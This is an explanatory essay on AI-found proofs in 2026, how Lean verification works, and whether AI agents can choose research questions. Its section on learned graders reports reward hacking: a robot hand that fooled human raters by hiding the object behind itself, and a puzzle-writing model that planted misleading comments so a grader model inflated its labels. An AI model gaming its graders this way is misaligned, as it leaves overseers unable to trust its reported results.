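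### Hundreds of manuscripts and three large claims

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, many with Lean proofs. It warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors. The number alone is hard to interpret because a manuscript may settle a famous conjecture or a question few people had tried. Later that month, at a meeting at the Royal Society in London, many mathematicians complained that AI companies were releasing papers almost nobody could follow.

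Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. On 18 October, the model produced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how long waves can stay sharply focused, and a Lean version followed the next day. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment in every direction. Two mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case of Kakeya in 2025.

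The second result is OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had assumed in hundreds of papers. Suppose a logical formula has n variables, each true or false, and consists of conditions on three variables at a time. Trying every combination to see whether all the conditions can hold takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth, so the task always needs about 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ > 0. OpenAI published the disproof and its Lean version, and three specialists in the field agreed to lead an outside review. Even if the disproof is correct, it need not give an algorithm fast enough to use.

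The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four known fundamental forces, and another of the Millennium problems. The prize requires a proof that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", which rules out particles without mass. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence. It held back its 1,147-page proof and asked five outside physicists to assess it first. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines, states the right theorem, but wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the proof itself.

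### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the 2026 results concerns prime numbers. For numbers s with real part above 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and a standard method extends it to other complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part exactly 1/2. If so, the usual formula for the number of primes below x is off by less than √x · ln x / 8π for all but small x. Below 10²⁰ there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes, and the error would be less than 20 billion.

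In August 2026 an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude proved a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product of a request to work on the Riemann hypothesis itself. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution. By October an AI system had proved the "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis, under which the zeros stay a fixed distance away from real part 1 but need not all lie on the line at 1/2. Human experts have worked through that proof, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

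On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper. According to his account, summarised in Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), serious work began on 6 October and the breakthrough came on 15 November. He set the direction, but Claude supplied important ideas for combining existing methods, some of them from areas he did not know well. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the note, in which he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

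The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, checked the code within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, and experts in number theory had vetted its wording.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file of raw logical steps.
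3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different languages, accepted every step.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Andrew Sutherland, who compiled all 175,187 files himself, also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume what it should prove. One checker took about three minutes and another about 28 minutes. No person has read the proof in full, but an error would have to escape all these programs, so the result is better checked than many theorems that mathematicians accept.

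Google followed on 25 November with six papers from Cogentic, a group of agents built on its Gemini 4 model. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, reports that people supplied only the first prompt. The main claim is about splitting a whole number n into prime factors. Specialists describe the running time of such algorithms by

L[a] = exp(c · (ln n)^a · (ln ln n)^(1−a))

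where c is a constant and a smaller a means slower growth. Cogentic claims a proof that one algorithm always runs in L[1/3], while the best proven result, from 1992, was L[1/2]. Programs that people already use are thought to run in L[1/3], so the advance would be in certainty more than in speed, and it does not threaten encryption. The 1992 algorithm also relied on random choices and Cogentic's does not, which would make the result even more surprising. It needs the kind of outside checking that the Riemann proof received.

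By early December 2026, the large results stood as follows.

| Result | Formal proof | Checks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with outside force | Yes | Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but it differs from the paper |
| Navier–Stokes, without force | Not established | Incomplete while a data file is missing |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | Yes | Five physicists accept it; the full written proof is unpublished |
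| Local smoothing; Exponential Time Hypothesis | Yes | Written and formal proofs published for review |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Several independent checkers accept it |
| Factoring whole numbers | Not established | None established |

### Go's verifier without Go's board

Mathematics has an exact verifier, as Go does, but a person still has to check what was verified. The rules of Go are enough to determine who won a game. Lean can check whether a proof establishes the statement someone typed, but a person has to make sure that this is the intended statement. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that James Maynard of the University of Oxford made this point before the checks had finished, when he put the chance that the Riemann proof was correct at "98 or 99 percent". Many experts will examine the statement of a famous conjecture, but few would do so for each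 of 722 manuscripts.

Mathematics also offers a much wider choice of moves than Go. A Go player picks one of a few hundred points, but the next line of a proof has no fixed list of options and can define a new object or state a new intermediate theorem. Knowledge from human mathematics narrows the choice, and every system described here that produced long proofs started from it, as AlphaGo started from human games. Mathematics has had no equivalent of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. Such a system would have to rediscover mathematics from the axioms.

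Partial results help to make up for the wide choice. Lean can check an intermediate theorem before the main proof is finished, so agents can keep each proven step and build on it. This resembles the partial credit, described in the last section, that let a small language model learn to build factories. But Lean doesn't show whether an intermediate theorem is useful, whereas the value function in Go estimates progress. In the Navier–Stokes work, the agents and OpenAI's researchers had to judge which ideas were promising, and the researchers made part of this judgment when they moved agents onto the problem after the first success.

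### Old methods or new ones

In March 2026, Tao said mathematicians were "pretty sure" the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge's account fits the second possibility, since Claude combined existing methods from several areas. Such a combination can still be a major discovery. If 1,000 methods are in use, there are about 166 million ways to choose three of them, and no mathematician knows all 1,000. A model that has read about every method is well placed to find the rare combination that works.

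The Yang–Mills proof looks more like the completion of a human programme. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, saw "no obvious showstoppers" in Balaban's approach and thinks that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. In his view, the machine supplied labour and persistence for an approach that people had already found. He knows of no such starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". That half of the problem is therefore a useful test of whether models can succeed without a human starting point.

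Others see more originality. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which have certified the logic of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but not yet extracted its ideas, look forward to work that will explain "the new ideas in this proof". Steven Strogatz of Cornell University credits both partners, and compares Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Nobody can settle how original the proof is until someone understands it. The Clay Mathematics Institute expects the route to human understanding to be "arduous" (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026).

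Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, worked on the Riemann hypothesis for almost 12 years and wrote a proof without AI. An incomplete draft of about 900 pages became public on the same day as Alpöge's proof. His former adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford University, considers the draft credible and without major gaps, and says it takes a completely different approach. If Masullo's proof holds up, one person was able to prove the theorem without AI, and the machine's advantage was speed, since it took about six weeks. Conrad also called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

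In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further and argue that a real proof must be something people can share, follow and learn from. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". The code establishes that the hypothesis is true, so every theorem that assumed it is now established too. But mathematicians also want proofs for the methods they contain, and a method that only a machine can use contributes less to mathematics. Tao compares AI to a guide who shows people one path to a waterfall, after which they spend less time looking for other paths.

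The results also differ in how far they go beyond what experts believed. Most mathematicians already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so the proof confirmed their judgement. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was also widely assumed to be true, so a disproof would overturn expert judgement in the sense set out at the start. If the review confirms the disproof, it is the stronger candidate for going beyond human knowledge.

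### Counting the failures

Companies announce the problems their models solve and say much less about the others. OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem and several more, using about 300 billion tokens. About 170 billion of these were used on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and they produced one other solution that OpenAI announced at the time. Even this is not a fair success rate, because OpenAI moved agents away from the remaining problems after a few days. A count of 722 manuscripts also means little without the number of problems attempted.

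When researchers fixed the list of problems beforehand, success rates were much lower than the headlines suggest. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of Epoch's Erdős problems within the fixed budget, or 7% counting every reported success. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof is stronger and had far more computing power, so it might do much better on the same list. AlphaEvolve's published results include the number of problems on which it only matched the best known result, and the Andrews–Curtis team reported how many problems it could not solve.

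One new theorem is enough to make the case that AI systems can go beyond human knowledge in mathematics, even though failed attempts go unreported. But forecasting how quickly machines will solve the next hundred problems requires data on the failures too, along with the cost of each attempt and how much human guidance it received.

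## Problems without an agreed score

According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, most recent AI-enabled discoveries have been in areas where people can check results fairly quickly, such as mathematics. Much of science, medicine and policy has no quick check, and the transfer claim is about work of this kind. Go gives a learning system five things that such work often lacks:

1. Fixed rules determine which moves are legal.
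2. A computer can simulate the consequences of any move exactly.
3. Every game ends with a result that nobody disputes.
4. Games are short and cheap, so a program can play millions of them.
5. A copy of the program always provides an opponent of matching strength.

### Choosing a research question

A scientist deciding what to study next has almost none of these. Nobody can list every question a scientist could ask, because new instruments and concepts make new questions possible. Scientists also have to run experiments because no simulator can predict their results in general.

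Scientists score research through peer review, citations and prizes, but these scores are unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Those reviewers were judging finished papers, whereas someone choosing a research question has to judge it before anyone has done the work.

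Learning by repetition is also slow. If it takes five years to find out whether a question was worth pursuing, a scientist who pursues one at a time sees about eight results in a 40-year career. A company could pursue 1,000 questions at once, but the results would arrive after five years, too late to help it choose any of the 1,000. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, could use what it learned from one day's games in the next day's games.

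A Go program learns little from games it always wins or always loses, and an equal opponent keeps the game at a useful level of difficulty. Research has no such mechanism, so a large part of choosing a research question well is finding one that is hard enough to matter and easy enough to answer.

AI research is a relatively favourable field for agents because its experiments run on computers, often within hours. If agents can't do open-ended work there, they are unlikely to do it in fields where each experiment takes a year.

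### When the goal gets in the way

Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) summarises a 2026 talk by Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind. In its account, she argues that Move 37 shows what optimisation can do once someone has supplied the objective, but that in science, deciding what counts as progress "is the actual work". In AI work on famous mathematical problems, people have already supplied the objective. For example, a mathematician posed the Riemann hypothesis, and generations of others agreed that it mattered, long before any AI system worked on it.

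A fixed objective can also prevent discovery. Raileanu takes this argument from *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a book by the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. Someone trying to build a personal computer in the 1800s could not have done it by improving the abacus. They would have needed the vacuum tube, which engineers developed for radio. The argument depends only on the claim that some necessary steps look useless when judged by the final goal. Stanley and Lehman go further and claim that nobody ever invented a prerequisite of a major invention with that invention in mind. This is too sweeping, because engineers on large projects often invent parts for a planned machine.

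Lehman and Stanley had demonstrated this in 2011 with simulated robots in a maze. Small neural networks steered the robots, and an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly made random changes to the networks and kept the best ones. The ordinary version of the algorithm scored each network by how close its robot finished to the goal. The harder maze had a dead end near the goal, and the correct route initially led away from the goal. Robots stuck in the dead end therefore scored better than robots that had started along the correct route.

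In the alternative, called novelty search, distance to the goal did not affect which networks survived. If a robot finished at point x, its network's score was

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest points at which other robots, current or earlier, had finished. Once many robots had ended up in the dead end, finishing there earned very little, so the search moved on to places no robot had reached. Novelty search found the goal in 39 of 40 runs, while the ordinary search found it in three.

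Novelty search suited the maze because the walls limited where a robot could go, so a search that kept reaching new places would eventually reach the goal. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places outside forever, and novelty search rarely succeeded. Lehman and Stanley had also chosen to measure the difference between robots only by where they finished, and scientists have no comparable measure of how much two ideas differ.

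A poor measure of novelty can trap a system. Dharna and colleagues recount how the programmer Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red by rewarding it for every screen that looked unlike earlier ones. The agent left its first room, then stopped near some animated water and flowers, whose movement kept changing the screen enough to earn the reward. Whidden fixed this by requiring a bigger difference between screens. He could see at once that the agent was no longer exploring, but it is much harder to tell whether an unusual research idea is a distraction.

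### Learned graders

Raileanu suggests keeping a varied population of ideas and scoring them for novelty and interest as well as performance. As a stopgap, she would have a language model judge what people would find interesting. Such a judge is one form of learned grader. Developers can also train a network to predict human ratings, or have a language model mark each attempt against a list of criteria, called a rubric.

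A learned grader only approximates the judgement it replaces, and its errors do more harm when the search is intensive. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is worthless but mistakenly gets the highest score. Choosing the top-scoring attempt out of ten will then select a worthless one about 1% of the time. Among 10,000 attempts, at least one such mistake is almost certain. A longer search usually finds a better move in Go, but with a flawed grader it may only find an attempt whose score is too high.

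Human graders can also be fooled. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one in which the hand came closer to grasping an object. The system learned from these choices to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

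A language model used as a grader failed in a similar way in ACES, a system for generating varied programming puzzles. One model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began to add comments claiming that simple, unrelated code required advanced skills. The second model copied these claims into its labels, so the collection looked far more varied than it was. Hiding the comments from the second model solved the problem. Raileanu's stopgap could have the same problem, since a model judging whether an idea is interesting may respond to how the idea's author describes it.

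The researchers could correct both systems because they could recognise a real grasp or a simple program when they looked closely. They would find it much harder to judge a research proposal that was better than any they could write themselves.

### Measurements of the world

Silver and Sutton would replace such judgements with their grounded rewards. They list dozens of possible signals, including cost, crop yields and energy consumption. They also cite a hypothesis that pursuing even one signal well enough in a complex world might produce broad intelligence, because success would require many skills.

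Measurements would help an agent search for a stronger material, because tensile strength doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the recipe. But someone still has to decide whether strength matters more than cost or weight, and whether materials research is worth funding at all. Grounded rewards address the worry that human raters will reject good but unfamiliar methods. They leave Raileanu's objection largely unanswered, because the user still sets the broad goal and so decides what counts as progress.

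Measurements can also reward the wrong thing. In a 2002 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They withheld capacitors, which engineers would normally use to regulate the timing. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but it was a radio receiver amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The score rewarded any strong output that looked stable for two thousandths of a second, whatever its source.

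DeepMind's work on nuclear fusion had a more serious version of this problem. Its RL controller learned to use magnetic coils to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, stable inside a reactor. Physicists who had worked for years on their own controllers were surprised that it worked, and more surprised that it used coils meant for another purpose. They asked the team not to do this again, because it strained the machine and might eventually break it. Like AlphaGo with move 37, the controller had found a strategy that experts would have rejected. But here the experts had a good reason, a risk of physical damage that doesn't exist in Go and that the reward left out.

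### Generated tasks

Developers can make up for the lack of easy repetition by having software generate practice tasks. Raileanu's team built DiscoBench, which can produce more than 400 million AI research tasks by varying the problem and the part of the system that an agent may change. Air Street Press reports that training agents on a larger and more varied set of tasks improved their performance on tasks they had not seen.

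This is encouraging evidence that skill at research can carry over from one task to another. But each task comes with a problem and a way to measure success, so agents get little practice in choosing problems. In MLGym, an earlier collection of research tasks from Raileanu's team, agents improved their scores by adjusting settings and swapping one known network design for another, but they did not invent methods that an expert would adopt.

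### Agents given a researcher's question

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on real open-ended research. They gave the agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that no longer resembles what it was built for. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and separate credits for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the two submissions then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

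They rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial data sets and abandoned them too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not work.

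Neither agent started over, although each had spent less than half of its model budget and its own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. They responded to criticism by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. In Go, a value function would have shown that the position was getting worse, and the search would have moved on to other moves. These agents received similar warnings but did not act on them effectively.

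The AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, which suggests that a learned grader could help train better research agents. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that their trial cannot establish this. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. One of the outside reviewing tools had also recommended accepting early drafts.

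Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and had already answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them harsher. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, so the result does not depend on one model. But both models came out before GPT-6 Astra, and newer systems might do better.

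Better results from a blind review would not necessarily be stronger evidence, because a developer could easily generate and submit many papers and report only the successes. A machine-written paper has passed peer review at a conference workshop, but it was one of three submitted. The trial avoids selective reporting by grading every paper from its main runs. However, the researchers supplied the questions, so even a success would not have shown that agents can choose good ones.

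### What OpenAI's agents leave to people

Developers see far more of this work than outsiders do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a member of the research organisation worked.

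People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand or stop a project. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The post doesn't distinguish between a brief correction and a new idea that saved the project, so we can't tell from this figure how much the agents contributed. OpenAI also measured success only where it could find a definite outcome, which probably excluded much of the most open-ended work.

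High-level planning accounted for a tiny share of the text that agents produced. This is weak evidence about their ability to plan, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines. OpenAI may also leave such decisions to people because it wants to control them itself. Still, the small share and the rate of intervention together give little support to the idea that agents already choose research directions well. All these figures are OpenAI's own, and an AI system classified the successes.

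### A disputed discovery in biology

Anthropic claims that its agents have made a discovery with much less direction. It announced on 23 September 2026 that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the company's biologists had asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched genetic databases for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 examples and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

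The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists use to edit genes. The agents had to decide what was interesting, much like choosing a research question. Nobody yet knows what the new system does, so it is too early to say whether the agents chose well. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results "very interesting" but preliminary and noted that they do not show gene editing.

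Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had shared key ones with Claude, which they had used for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre suggests in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that Anthropic may have used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists could not see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that the company used his work.

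If Claude had learned about the pattern from Mestre's group, finding it would count as capture. If Anthropic's account is right, the agents went beyond the published literature but found something that Mestre's group already knew, much as AlphaGo Zero rediscovered professional corner sequences. That would show that the system could have extended human knowledge if the group had not found the pattern first.

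AlphaGo Zero's independence was easy to establish because DeepMind trained it without any human games. Claude's is much harder to show because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and Anthropic had not published the exact prompts. Anthropic also acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims to have discovered only the pattern beside it. Published work could therefore also have helped the agents find that pattern.

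One useful test would be to give the same databases and instructions to a model whose training ended before Mestre's group began using Claude. If it found the pattern, leaked conversations could not be the reason. If it failed, the result would be ambiguous, because an older model would also be less capable. Anthropic could also release the agents' logs, which would show how they narrowed the search but not where their ideas came from. Such disputes would be easier to settle with a dated public record of what people know, which exists for Go and chess but not for unpublished research.

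### Waiting for results

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether a shortage of suitable data could stop AI from taking over most work. It considers a possible "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve the methods for building AI and each improvement helps them make the next one faster, without needing many more computer chips.

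The author expects two shortages to slow this process. Developers now improve training data partly by paying experts to demonstrate their work, but once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better examples itself. AI systems will also invent techniques that no human textbook explains, and they may understand these less well than existing techniques.

The argument that a lack of human data will not stop the acceleration is mathematical. Suppose successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If the lack of data makes each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. On this view, the shortages are unlikely to more than double the total time.

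This works only if the delay shrinks along with the rest of the step. Suppose instead that every improvement needs a six-month experiment, however clever the researcher is. The same steps then take 18, 12 and 9 months, and no later step can take less than six. Forethought's assumption is reasonable for AI research, where many experiments run on computers, but less plausible for drugs, crops or social policy.

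For work outside AI research, the author expects the explosion to produce learning methods that need no more examples than people do. Methods can transfer between tasks even when particular skills do not. A network trained on chess can't play Go, for example, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, four months would provide about 300 years of experience per job. Companies might refuse to share such data, but the author expects high payments, exclusive agreements and competition to persuade most of them. AI would then learn to automate most work in competitive industries within about a year.

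Those 300 years of experience would still contain no result that takes longer than four months to appear. A system might learn bookkeeping from them, because mistakes there show up quickly, but it could not learn whether a treatment prevents disease ten years later or whether a research question was worth asking. Records of past projects could supply some of the missing results, but only for questions that people chose to pursue. A system trained on those records might match the judgement of good scientists, yet it would have little evidence about the ideas they wrongly rejected.

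Forethought's forecast also starts from AI that can already match human researchers, and it acknowledges that data shortages might significantly delay such AI. There is plenty of code to learn from but much less material that demonstrates good research taste, and skills learned through RL still seem to transfer poorly. Similarly, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run the experiments but could not tell which ones were worth running.
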